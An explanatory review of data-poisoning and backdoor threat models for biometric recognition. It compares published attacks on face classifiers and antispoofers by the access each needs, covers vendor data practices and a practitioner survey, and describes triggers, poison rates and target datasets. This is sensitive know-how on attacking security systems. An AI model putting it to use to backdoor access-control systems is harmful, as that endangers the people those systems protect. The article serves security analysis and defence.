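# Threat models for data poisoning in deployed biometric systems

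## When does a biometric system learn, and from whose data?

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from their biological and behavioural characteristics, such as the shape of a face, the ridges of a fingertip or the dynamics of a signature. This definition closely follows ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the international standard for the field's terms, which includes both verification and identification in biometric recognition. In verification, the system checks a person's claim to an identity, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. In identification, the system searches its records for a match without such a claim, as when someone searches a mugshot database for a figure in surveillance footage.

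Modern face recognition relies on deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights from examples, so bad examples can produce a bad network. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters the data a system learns from so that it later misbehaves. Researchers have published many such attacks on face recognition, usually assuming that the attacker can already change the training data or influence the training itself. Whether anyone can do this to a working phone or office door depends on when the system learns, and from whose data.

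### Four phases

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) splits the life of a biometric system into development, enrolment, recognition and template updating. Different people supply the data in each phase, and the network itself changes only during development.

In development, the maker of the system trains a network on a large labelled collection: many photographs per person, each tagged with the person it shows. These people are usually strangers to the eventual users. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, an early Google system of this kind, used 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people. Their training method works on three images at a time. Two of them, a and p, show the same person, while n shows somebody else, and the procedure adjusts the weights to bring about

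‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

Here f is the network and α is a margin, which Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2. Two photographs of one person must end up closer together than photographs of two different people, with α setting the minimum gap. Their training runs took 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a computing cluster, too long to repeat whenever somebody joins a company.

At enrolment the data come from the user. The system takes one or more pictures of her, and the network, whose weights are now fixed, converts each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The system stores the result as her template. During recognition, the system converts a picture of whoever is in front of the camera in the same way and accepts the person if the new embedding is close enough to the stored one. Recognition changes neither the weights nor the template.

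In some designs, some learning also takes place at enrolment. Lovisotto and colleagues tried three ways of comparing a new sample with a template, and one of them, a one-class support vector machine, fits a small boundary around the user's enrolled samples. This learning uses only that user's samples and affects only that user's account.

Because faces age, grow beards and appear in bad light, some systems update their templates after a successful recognition, either adding the new sample or replacing an older one with it. Huang and Xiang (2026), in *Let the Gallery Learn Itself*, propose this for roadside cameras that the same cyclists pass every day. Their design keeps the original enrolment embedding permanently, adds up to 30 later ones, discards the oldest of those when space runs out, and does not change the network. In a simulation of heads turned 45 degrees, correct identifications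 rose from 71.2 to 94.5 per cent. The new samples come from whoever the system has just accepted. This is normally the enrolled user, but Lovisotto and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit updating to get his own face into somebody else's template.

### Embeddings, similarity and the threshold

Real embeddings are long. InsightFace, the open software that Huang and Xiang used, outputs 512 numbers per face. Three invented numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an office door system holds templates for two employees:

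- Ana: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- Ben: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

Each list, read as an arrow, has length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Systems of this kind commonly rescale embeddings to length 1 so that only the direction counts. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows. For arrows of length 1, it is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

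On Monday morning Ana walks up to the door, and the network converts her picture into (0.6, 0.8, 0). Her similarity to her own template is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and to Ben's it is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The system declares a match when the similarity is above a set threshold. Huang and Xiang set theirs at 0.5, so Ana matches only herself. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance design built on the same InsightFace software, uses 0.35, which would let Ana claim to be Ben and get in.

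Lowering the threshold raises the false acceptance rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, while raising it locks out more legitimate users. Huang and Xiang chose the point at which the two error rates were equal on a separate set of test faces. The suitable threshold also depends on the network. Using the same comparison method for both networks, Lovisotto and colleagues arrived at a cut-off distance of 0.959 for a FaceNet model and 0.590 for VGG16.

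A new employee, Chloe, arrives. The network converts her picture into (0.6, −0.8, 0), which scores 0 against Ana and −0.48 against Ben, so the door stays shut. An administrator enrols her, and the system writes those three numbers into its database under her name. The next morning, a slightly different picture of her gives (0.8, −0.6, 0).

| Template | Similarity to Chloe's new picture |
|---|---|
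| Ana | 0.28 |
| Ben | −0.36 |
| Chloe | 0.96 |

The door opens, and the only change since the day before is one extra row in a database, which at full length would take up about 2 kilobytes by the figures in *City Sentinel*. Schroff and colleagues trained a network with 140 million weights, and enrolling Chloe in a system built on it would change none of them. Ana's picture would still score 0.96 against her own template and 0.48 against Ben's. If Chloe had been malicious, she could have stored a strange template under her own name, but she could not have changed how the network converts anyone else's face into a template.

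### Why new users need no retraining

Many poisoning experiments instead use closed-set recognition, which *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) defines as the setting where everyone the system has to recognise already appears in the training set. The network is then a classifier with one output per person, and its last layer holds separate weights for each person. To admit Chloe, the developer would have to add an output for her and retrain the network with her photographs included in the training set. If she had tampered with those photographs, she would have poisoned the model.

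In open-set recognition, enrolled users need not appear in the training data. The network places faces so that distance reflects likeness, a task known as metric learning, but it cannot name anyone. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition against attacks, separates the two settings in the same way. Ideally, the largest distance between two pictures of one person is smaller than the smallest distance between pictures of two different people, including people the network has never met. Liu and colleagues concede that this is hard to achieve because one face varies so much and different faces can look so alike, but the method works well enough to be useful. Schroff and colleagues tested their network on about a million images of people who were absent from its training set, and it also reached 99.63 per cent accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the standard public test.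 As Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) note in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, the operator can therefore update the database of enrolled faces without retraining the network.

Biometrics researchers also use "open-set" in a second sense. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and Rudd, 2017) and *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026), a search is open-set when the person in the picture may not be enrolled. This sense concerns the stored templates, not the training set. A system can therefore be open-set in the sense of Liu and colleagues while running a closed-set search, for instance on a picture of somebody who is certainly enrolled. The relationship to the training set is the one that matters for poisoning, because it determines whether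 a user's data ever affect the network's weights.

Open-set networks serve both verification and identification. Verification compares a sample only with the template of the claimed identity. Identification compares it with the templates of "all enrolled identities", as the US standards institute NIST puts it in its glossary entry *One to Many*. Searching more templates produces more false matches. If a system wrongly accepts one comparison in 1,000, searching 10,000 templates for someone who isn't enrolled will produce ten false matches on average. Poor images also make identification less reliable. When Pangelinan and colleagues fixed a threshold on good mugshots and then degraded the search images, the system's success rate at recognising that an enrolled person was enrolled fell below 2 per cent. An attack success rate measured in one-to-one verification on clean photographs is therefore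 a poor guide to how often the attack would succeed in a police search.

### The components before the matcher

A working face recognition system usually chains several networks. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) describe the sequence in *SoK*. A detector finds the face and marks landmarks such as the eyes. A geometric step, which involves no learning, crops and straightens the face. An antispoofer then tries to reject printed photographs and replayed videos of a person. Pictures that pass go to the feature extractor, the network that produces the embedding, and the matcher compares that embedding with the database. In their setup, a picture goes through the same chain at enrolment and at verification.

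The three networks are trained separately, each on its own data with its own kind of label. Le Roux and colleagues trained their detectors on WIDER-Face, which contains pictures annotated with face positions, and their antispoofers on CelebA-Spoof, whose labels distinguish live faces from fakes. They trained only the feature extractors on identity labels, using the MS1MV2 dataset. A biometric product's training data can therefore consist of three separate datasets, possibly from three suppliers, and an attacker may need to reach only one of them.

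### Poisoning, backdoors and threat models

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places data poisoning in the training stage, where the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training samples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the weights directly, as a dishonest supplier might. Evasion alters only the input to a finished model and needs no access to training. For example, someone might wear specially printed glasses to pass as another person on camera.

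A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when somebody presents a chosen pattern or person, called the trigger. Researchers have used small coloured patches, sunglasses and earrings as triggers, and Guo and colleagues used the attacker's own face. The network performs as before on ordinary inputs, so routine accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input, which here means that somebody has to present the trigger at the sensor.

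The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. Le Roux and colleagues used a rate of 5 per cent for the feature extractors in poison-label attacks, which also change the labels; clean-label attacks leave the labels correct. Guo and colleagues trained on 2,904,084 photographs of 8,077 people, and 5 per cent of a dataset that size would be about 145,000 photographs. However, their network learned from pairs of images, so their poison rate is a share of pairs and is not directly comparable with Le Roux and colleagues' rate.

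A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In Guo and colleagues' model, the attacker wants to pass as any enrolled user by showing his own face, knows the whole system, and fully controls training. They admit that such control may seem a strong assumption, and defend it with the case of a company that buys a trained model from a service provider. Lovisotto and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. Their attacker has one photograph of the victim and physical access to the sensor, but cannot influence training, because a phone's network arrives already trained and out of his reach.

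The terms "white-box" and "black-box" mean different things in different papers. Vassilev and colleagues use them to describe the attacker's knowledge of the system, which is complete in a white-box attack and minimal or absent in a black-box attack. Le Roux and colleagues call an attack black-box if it uses only data poisoning, and white-box if the attacker also manipulates the training procedure. A black-box attack in their sense still requires write access to the vendor's training set, which someone standing at an office door is unlikely to have.

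Lovisotto and colleagues distinguish poisoning the network from poisoning a user's template. To poison the network, an attacker needs access to the developer's data or weights, normally before the product ships. Every customer who installs that network gets the backdoor, and it can affect people who enrol long afterwards. An attacker poisons a template by getting a bad sample into a user's record, at enrolment or during a later update, which leaves the network unchanged. Strictly speaking, the definition that Vassilev and colleagues give does not cover template poisoning, because the network's training stage is already over. Deleting a poisoned template and enrolling the user again under supervision removes the problem. Re-enrolment does not help if the network is poisoned, because the same corrupted weights compute the new template.

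## What do published poisoning attacks allow the attacker to do?

An attacker who wants to open an office door by poisoning its face recognition system needs several kinds of access. Papers often grant them all together, under one heading such as "insider" or "black-box". Five assumptions are worth separating:

- The attacker can add, replace or edit training samples.
- He can choose the labels on those samples, for instance by tagging a picture of himself "Ana".
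- He knows the model or its training procedure, or can change them.
- The victim is one of the classes that the model learns in training.
- He can later present the trigger at the sensor.

Different people hold these kinds of access. A data supplier can alter samples and perhaps labels, an engineer at the vendor can change the training procedure, and anybody can walk up to the camera. Whether the victim is among the training classes depends on how the maker built the system, so it is easy to leave out of a list of attacker capabilities. NIST's taxonomy lists six capabilities, none of which concerns who appears in the training set: control of training data, labels, the model, its source code and test data, plus the ability to send queries.

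Suciu and colleagues tried earlier to separate such bundles in their *Technical Report* (2018), which scores attacks separately on what the attacker knows about the features, the algorithm and the training examples, and on how much he can change. They also flagged authors' unstated assumptions. One poisoning attack, for example, implicitly relied on the attacker knowing every feature, and its evaluation did not cover attackers without that knowledge. Their scheme has no column for the victim's place among the training classes either.

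### The office badge

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) imagine a company that replaces staff badges with face recognition, as Baidu was already doing. The attacker wants the system to identify him as an employee who can enter most of the rooms. He works on the team that collects and labels the training photographs, or has compromised somebody who does. He knows nothing about the neural network or the other training photographs. He adds a few samples of his own, each labelled with the employee's name. Chen and colleagues call these the weakest assumptions in the poisoning literature and contrast them with earlier attacks that poisoned as much as 20 per cent of the training set.

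The experiment used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people from the YouTube Aligned Face dataset. The trained model was DeepID, a classifier with one output per person, and a match counted only when the model's confidence exceeded 0.85.

Their smallest attack used five copies of a single photograph, each with slight random noise and labelled with another person's name. After training, the classifier assigned that photograph and 20 new noisy copies of it to the wrong person every time, in all ten repetitions. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.50 and 97.85 per cent, against 97.83 per cent without poisoning. Because the test used only versions of the poisoned photograph, it does not establish that a new picture of the attacker, taken at the door, would also work.

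In an accessory attack, Chen and colleagues pasted the same purple sunglasses onto 57 pictures of various people and labelled all of them as the target. About 90 per cent of other faces with those sunglasses then passed as the target, while a different pair never worked. In another version, the researchers made the glasses faint in the training pictures, so that a human checker would overlook them, and fully visible at the test. With 57 poisoned pictures, this attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time using medium-sized purple sunglasses, but only 7.25 per cent of the time using large black-framed glasses. With 577, the success rate exceeded 90 per cent for every pair tested.

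The 57 poisoned samples made up about 0.01 per cent of the whole dataset, which understates the scale of the attack. Training drew 90 images per person in each pass, however many that person had, so the poisoned samples' chance of being drawn depended on their share of the target's images. An average person in the dataset had about 470 images, so 57 extra samples would make up roughly a ninth of that person's new total.

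Chen and colleagues also tried real glasses. They photographed five friends from five angles, in sunglasses and in reading glasses. To test each friend, they added photographs of the other four and a varying number of digitally edited pictures to the training set. With the sunglasses, two friends passed as the target in every photograph after 40 poisoned samples, but the other three did not, even after 200. With the reading glasses, every friend passed in at least one of their five photographs after 80 samples.

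### Why the employees have to be in the training set

The badge attack depends on the insider labelling a picture of sunglasses "Ana". This works only if the network has an output for Ana and learns from the photographs within his reach. Chen and colleagues' experiment meets both conditions because the 1,283 people in the training set are also the people the system has to recognise.

An office door system that uses a vendor's network and stored templates meets neither condition. The vendor doesn't know of Ana, so its network has no output for her, and her employer collects no training photographs. An insider at the vendor could poison the training data but would have no "Ana" label to target. The Master Key and other open-set backdoors try to get around this obstacle.

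Chen and colleagues' tests on a second network, VGG-Face, show that an attack can succeed by poisoning only the data used to train the last layer. Other researchers had trained the network's first 37 layers on 2.6 million pictures of celebrities. Chen and colleagues treated these layers as clean, kept them unchanged, and trained only the last layer on the poisoned data. This is fairly close to a commercial arrangement in which a customer gets the feature extractor from outside and adapts a small part of the system to its own staff. The attack was harder than before but still worked. Five noisy copies of one photograph still succeeded every time. The sunglasses attack now needed 230 samples to pass a 90 per cent success rate, and the version with faint glasses reached 95 per cent with 1,154.

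A clean feature extractor is therefore not enough to protect a company that trains a classifier on its own employees. If the company instead stores templates and compares embeddings, it has no last layer to train, so poisoned photographs of its staff can corrupt only the templates. Chen and colleagues noted in 2017 that commercial services already let customers train their own face recognition models, as in the first arrangement.

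### Later attacks on face classifiers

Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *MakeupAttack*, still used the closed-set design, but with newer networks than those of 2017. Their trigger was a style of make-up, which a generator network added to the pictures. They trained three kinds of network on 62 people from the PubFig dataset, with 72 pictures each, and on 270 people from VGGFace2, with 500 each. They poisoned 10 per cent of the training pictures and gave every poisoned picture the target's label. The attack's success rate averaged 96.03 per cent on PubFig and 99.83 per cent on VGGFace2. The make-up in the test pictures also came from the generator, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work for a person wearing real make-up in front of a camera.

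Sun and colleagues describe the attack as black-box because the attacker only poisons data and queries the model, but their algorithm requires more access than that term suggests. At intervals during training, the attacker retrieves the best version of the model so far, compares its internal features for poisoned and genuine pictures, improves the generator and replaces the poisoned pictures in the training set. Few outsiders could do that to a vendor. However, the extra access was almost unnecessary. In a variant where the attacker prepares the pictures once and does not update them, average success was 95.41 and 99.67 per cent. This variant is more worrying for a vendor because a data supplier could carry it out.

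Control over labels made a much larger difference in the same tests. The simplest poison-label attack, which stamps a fixed patch on pictures and relabels them, had an average success rate of 100 per cent on PubFig. Two clean-label attacks, SIG and Refool, averaged 11 and 25 per cent. On the larger VGGFace2 selection, their averages rose to 49 and 68 per cent, and both exceeded 99 per cent on one of the three networks, so correct labels do not guarantee safety.

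Some researchers assume the attacker has no control over labels. In *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022), an insider has access to the training images but needs neither the labels nor the model, and later presents his own face with a patch on it. The victim is still one of the model's classes. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) also focuses on clean-label backdoors and warns especially about insiders.

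In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2021) used DeepID and YouTube Aligned Faces, as Chen and colleagues had four years earlier. They built 60 backdoored networks whose triggers were hats, masks, bow ties, false moustaches and sunglasses, singly or in pairs, and about 99 per cent of the poisoned pictures fooled the networks. They needed known backdoors to test a detector, so they could reasonably assume that the attacker controlled the whole network. The 99 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how easily an outsider could achieve the same result.

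Voice research has a similar gap between the access an attack requires and the results claimed for it. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes one attack that poisoned 1 per cent of the training data with converted voices and succeeded 99.94 per cent of the time. The survey also notes that an influential early attack needed full access to the model, which limits its use against production systems. In face recognition, Le Roux and colleagues call closed-set identity classifiers an unrealistic setting.

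### Antispoofers

That objection does not apply to antispoofers. An antispoofer sorts pictures or videos into live and spoof, and these classes are the same in training and deployment, so the attacker does not need a particular victim in the training set. If he can train the antispoofer to classify images with a certain pattern as live, the backdoor may also work when he impersonates people who enrol years later. He still needs a photograph or video of an enrolled person that the matcher will accept, because the backdoor only gets him past the liveness check.

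*A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) describes an attack on a network that detects replayed videos. The trigger is a faint flicker in the blue part of the picture. The attacker adds it to some of the live training videos, whose labels stay correct, and later to a replayed video of an enrolled user so that the network accepts it as live. The main training set, from the Replay-Attack dataset, contained 410 live and 1,200 replayed videos of 15 people. The backdoor was tested on videos of 20 people who were not in that set.

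The poison rate in this paper, which ranges from 10 to 50 per cent, is a share of the live videos only. A rate of 40 per cent means 164 videos, or about a tenth of the whole training set. At that rate, the attack succeeded at most 6.84 per cent of the time when the attacker picked videos at random, but up to 97.78 per cent of the time when the attacker picked those hardest to classify. At a poison rate of 10 per cent, the attack never succeeded more than 6 per cent of the time, however the videos were chosen.

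To find the hard videos, the attacker trains a substitute detector on all or most of the training data. He does not need the vendor's model, but he must read far more data than he changes. The attacker in Guo and colleagues' study does not control the labels, and on this network he needed wider access to the data to compensate. The trade-off varied with the network. Against InceptionI3D, random selection reached 91.55 per cent with 30 per cent of the live videos poisoned and the strongest flicker. On MSU-MFSD, a smaller dataset with 165 live training videos, the best attack reached 98.2 per cent at a poisoning rate of 40 per cent.

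Guo and colleagues also found that the flicker did not disrupt face recognition, which still identified the right person every time. However, they added the flicker to video files and left its use in front of a real camera to future work.

In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025), the trigger is a particular spoof, such as one person's face on a screen. The attacker takes pictures of live faces from the training set, hides facial features of that spoof in them and puts them back, still correctly labelled as live. The attacker needs to read and replace training pictures but does not need to know or change the spoofing detector.

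The attacker replaced a very large share of the live pictures. On the SiW dataset, the attack reached 100 per cent success with 50 per cent of them replaced for one antispoofer, STDN, and 60 per cent for another, PatchNet. On OULU-NPU, replacing 80 per cent brought success to only 43.33 per cent. Iwamatsu and colleagues write that detection accuracy hardly changed in the STDN case, but their summary gives an average error of 12.68 per cent before the attack and 19.06 per cent after it. A vendor that tested its product would have a fair chance of noticing this increase. PatchNet's error, however, stayed low, at 1.98 per cent.

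*Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) covers a related task, telling real faces from generated ones, which also has two fixed classes. The attacker knows neither the model nor the original data, but adds fake pictures labelled "real". This is also called a black-box attack.

The table lists the assumptions of each attack on a biometric system. "Not needed" means the attack works on the classes "live" and "spoof", whoever the victim is.

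| Work | Alters samples | Alters labels | Knows or changes model or training | Victim among training classes | Trigger in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Adds 5 to 1,154 | Yes | No | Yes | Edited pictures; photographs of people in real glasses |
| Zelenkova and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Patch on the attacker's picture |
| Sun and colleagues | 10% of all | Yes | Reads the model during training; a variant does not | Yes | Generated make-up |
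| Raj and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Attacker creates the network | Yes | Accessories pasted onto pictures |
| Guo and colleagues, 2022 | 10–50% of live videos | No | No, but reads most of the data for the best results | Not needed | Flicker added to video files |
| Iwamatsu and colleagues | 50–80% of live pictures in the main results | No | No | Not needed | A chosen spoof picture |

### Reasons for the assumptions

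Most of these researchers explain why an attacker might have such access. Guo and colleagues assume the developer buys its data from a third party and inspects it, so their attacker has to leave the labels correct and hide the trigger. Zelenkova and colleagues point out that many organisations lack the computing power to train a network and rent that power from cloud services. Sun and colleagues point to third-party platforms. Chen and colleagues assume an insider, citing two articles from security websites about insider threats in general.

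These accounts of who could reach the data are plausible, but none includes a measurement of how often anyone does. Outsourced data collection explains how a stranger could alter training samples, but not why Ana would be one of the training classes, since a vendor's data supplier has no idea who will one day enrol at Ana's office. The account also has to fit the amount of poison. One dishonest employee might slip 57 pictures into a collection of 600,000, but replacing half of all live pictures takes somebody who supplies or controls most of them.

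Other researchers assume a powerful attacker on purpose. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system, or a proposed defence, against the worst case. Biggio and Roli similarly note in *Wild Patterns* (2017) that attacks with perfect knowledge give an empirical upper bound on the damage. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) assumes the attacker has unrestricted access to all information about training, because it aims to prove a limit on what any attacker could achieve, and a limit that holds for a fully informed attacker also holds for one who knows less.

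Even these proofs limit what the attacker can change. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the data, the architecture and the weights at every step of training, but can alter at most n samples. The guarantee covers only up to n changes, so someone still has to decide what n is realistic for a given product.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cites Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in security that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Secrets leak, so a system that is safe only while its design stays secret is fragile. But the principle covers only knowledge, and poisoning requires write access. Publishing a network's architecture lets anyone study it but does not let them edit the training set. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) raises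 this objection to backdoor attacks on face recognition, since the attacker has no authority to modify the training data when the recognition model arrives already trained.

A worst-case assumption is legitimate when testing whether a defence holds. Zelenkova and colleagues deliberately picked a highly vulnerable model because a defence that works there has passed a hard test. But a high attack success rate on a model chosen for its weakness, or with access that few people have, shows only that the attack is possible under those conditions. Estimating the risk to a particular door also requires knowing who could obtain that access.

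## How separate is training from enrolment in real products?

Outsiders can't look up who has permission to edit a vendor's training set, but they can often learn from the vendor's security guides, privacy statements and contract terms whether anything a user does at enrolment can end up in the training data. On an iPhone or a Windows PC, it can't. When a company rents face recognition as an online service, it depends on the supplier, and at Amazon on a setting in the customer's account.

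### Phones and laptops

Apple trained the networks behind Face ID on more than a billion images, according to its *Facial matching security*. When someone enrols, the Secure Enclave, the device's isolated security processor, converts pictures of their face into a template and encrypts it. The phone then discards the pictures. The template never leaves the device, so neither Apple nor any backup receives it.

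Apple states that the billion images include infrared and depth images from studies whose participants gave informed consent, but not what share came from those studies or where the rest came from. The Loop's *Apple’s Craig Federighi answers some burning questions about Face ID* (2017) quotes Apple's head of software as saying that the collection "wasn't just something you could go pull off the internet". Training also needed detailed depth maps, which ordinary photographs lack. An attacker who planted doctored photographs on websites for Apple to collect would probably have had little success, at least with the depth data.

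Face ID's antispoofer is a separate network, and the same guide does not give the source of that network's training data. This omission matters because a backdoor in an antispoofer does not depend on who enrols.

Templates on Apple devices can change during use without altering the neural network. Face ID sometimes adds a new representation after a successful unlock. Apple's *Biometric security* describes Optic ID, the iris recognition in the Vision Pro headset, as updating its template after every successful authentication.

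The network may still change after the phone is sold. Biometric Update describes an Apple patent in which a software update delivers a new recognition network. The old network keeps unlocking the device while the new one runs in the background, and the device can convert existing templates to the new format. The patent doesn't prove that Face ID works this way, but it shows how an update could replace weights that are otherwise fixed. The new weights would again come from Apple, not from the phone's owner.

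Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system for PCs, also keeps enrolment local. It stores each user's templates in an encrypted database on the PC, and Microsoft states that the biometric data never leave the machine. Microsoft does collect diagnostic data, such as how often people sign in with their face and whether it works, but excludes biometric information from these reports.

Enrolling another person on a Windows PC can make face matching stricter for everyone who uses it, without retraining anything. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication*, which describes Windows 10, explains that a new face has to exceed a "machine-learned threshold" to match a template, and that this threshold rises when several people enrol on one machine. Since the threshold is machine-learned, Microsoft must have trained part of the system on somebody's data, but the document does not identify whose.

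Keeping templates on the device doesn't make them safe from every attacker. Fame Systems' *Windows Hello Under the Microscope* (2026) summarises an analysis by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which considered an attacker with administrator rights on the PC and found that the PC's security chip does not protect all the biometric data. In a hardened mode called Enhanced Sign-in Security, Windows creates face templates in an isolated environment and encrypts them with keys that only this environment can use. Both the weakness and the remedy concern the templates on one machine, so an attacker who took over that PC would be no closer to Microsoft's training data.

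### Rented face recognition

A company that wants face recognition on its office door can send pictures to an online service such as Microsoft's Azure Face or Rekognition, from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The supplier trains the networks, and the customer only enrols people. Microsoft approves Azure Face for controlling entry to airports, stadiums, offices and hospitals, and AWS also names building access as a use.

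Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Face* states explicitly that Microsoft does not use input or output data to train, retrain or improve the service, and that it does not store the pictures after analysis. Templates of enrolled people stay in Microsoft's cloud until the customer deletes them, while the temporary templates for single comparisons expire within 24 hours. Microsoft also offers an access role that can match faces but cannot add or delete enrolments. If a customer gives the computer at the door only this role, an attacker who hijacks that computer cannot use it to enrol himself.

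Microsoft's commitment covers only Microsoft. Azure Face provides no storage for photographs, so the firm that builds the door system must store any it wants to keep. If that firm later used them to train its own antispoofer, enrolment pictures would become training data.

Amazon's terms protect embeddings more strongly than pictures. A Rekognition "collection", the database that a customer searches, holds embeddings, which Amazon calls face vectors, and no pictures. In its service terms, AWS promises to use these vectors only to run the service or to comply with the law, unless the customer instructs otherwise in writing. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, however, it may store the images that customers submit and use them to improve its technology, including by training, unless the customer opts out.

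Suppose Chloe enrols at an office door built on Rekognition, and her employer has kept the default setting. Her photograph might be used for training, although her template is not. If her employer later opts out, AWS promises in its *AI services opt-out policies* to delete the copies it kept for improving the service, but this would not undo any training that had already used them.

These terms establish only what AWS may do. They do not specify how many customer pictures enter training, how AWS selects and labels them, or which of Rekognition's networks it trains on them. Training a feature extractor requires identity labels, which a customer's uploads may lack. Someone who walks past a customer's camera could, in principle, get a picture of themselves into the training pool, but they could not control its label or whether AWS used it.

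Rekognition's celebrity recognition feature does resemble the closed-set classifiers in many published attacks, because it recognises only the celebrities AWS's models were trained on. An attacker who wanted to be mistaken for a particular film star would have a class to target, but would still need to reach Amazon's training data. AWS also offers Custom Labels, a tool for training a model on a customer's own pictures, but tells customers not to use it for faces. This rules out the arrangement that made Chen and colleagues' second experiment possible, in which an employer trains the last layer on its own staff.

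*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* cites Hikvision and Invixium, which sell face recognition hardware for doors, as evidence that customers commonly enrol new faces and update old ones. This supports the idea that access-control products have a separate enrolment step, but it does not show how either company trains its networks.

The table sets out the four products for which the vendors' documents cover more than enrolment.

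| Product | Who trains the network | Location of templates | Can users' pictures train it? | Not stated in these documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face ID | Apple | User's device | No, Apple does not receive them | Source of the images from outside the consented studies; source of the antispoofer's data |
| Windows Hello (face) | Microsoft, by implication | User's PC | No, Microsoft does not receive them | Source of any training data |
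| Azure Face | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud | No, by Microsoft's own commitment | Source of the training data |
| Rekognition | AWS | AWS's cloud | Yes, unless the customer opts out | Source of the main training data; use made of customers' pictures |

In the two phone and PC systems, training is separate from enrolment by design, because the vendor never receives the pictures. With Azure Face, the pictures reach Microsoft's servers, so the separation depends on Microsoft keeping its promise to discard them, which customers have to take on trust.

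### A survey of AI practitioners

Vendors' documents cover single products. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) gives a broader picture of who can access training data. It reports a survey, conducted between April and July 2023, of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Asked whether third parties could access the training data, 71.6 per cent of participants said no, and another 6.6 per cent said the data were public.

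Most backdoors require access to both the model's training data and its inputs. Only 4.7 per cent of participants gave outsiders both, while 39.5 per cent gave them access to the inputs alone by letting them query the model. On these figures, an outsider is much more likely to be able to attack a model in use than to poison it.

Grosse and colleagues then compared practice with the assumptions in published research, using an earlier review of poisoning papers. Of 16 papers on attacks that reduce a model's accuracy, 13 altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and the other three altered more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 altered between 10 and 30 per cent, and 12 altered less. The team used the share of training data that participants took from public sources as a rough measure of how much an outsider could alter. The 10 to 30 per cent range that most papers studied was the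 least common, because participants tended to use either a lot of public data or none. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers have too much access.

This criticism applies more to Iwamatsu and colleagues' antispoofer attack, which replaced at least half of the live pictures, than to the badge attack, which needed only 57 poisoned ones. The main obstacle to the badge attack is that the victim's name must be among the training labels, and the survey included no question about this.

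The survey is also weak evidence about biometric vendors. The published breakdown of participants has no category for biometrics. About 16 per cent worked in healthcare, 14 per cent in cybersecurity and 9 per cent in the car industry. A third worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees. The researchers recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and 70 of the 271 participants answered only part of the questionnaire. The two figures on access to training data cover only about 78 per cent of participants. The answers are more than three years old.

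Grosse and colleagues use "third party" to mean any member of the public, as opposed to a company's own employees and clients. They acknowledge that their results cover only public access and that the real opportunities for attack may be larger. A company could truthfully report that no third party can access its data even if it employs the insider from the badge scenario.

Training data that third parties can't access may still contain material that outsiders created. Among participants with such data, 47.1 per cent used nothing from public sources, but at least 42 per cent used some, and one in ten took more than three quarters of their data from them. An attacker who can't enter a company's storage might still alter a picture on a website before the company copies it. Grosse and colleagues did not know what checks companies made on public data, so it is unknown what share of these companies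 such an attack would affect.

Almost half of the participants (48.1 per cent) also fine-tuned third-party models, training them further on their own data. Only 24.3 per cent said they used no third-party models. A company that fine-tunes may protect its own pictures well and still inherit a backdoor from the weights it started with. This is one of several ways to attack the supply chain without access to the company itself.

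### Is access to training data "frequently unrealistic"?

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* describes poisoning a feature extractor's training data as "frequently unrealistic" because access to the data is often restricted, and it gives training-time backdoors the lowest feasibility rating in its comparison of attacks. The paper cites no source where it makes the claim about restricted access. Its assessment also favours the attack it introduces, which works at enrolment and needs no training data.

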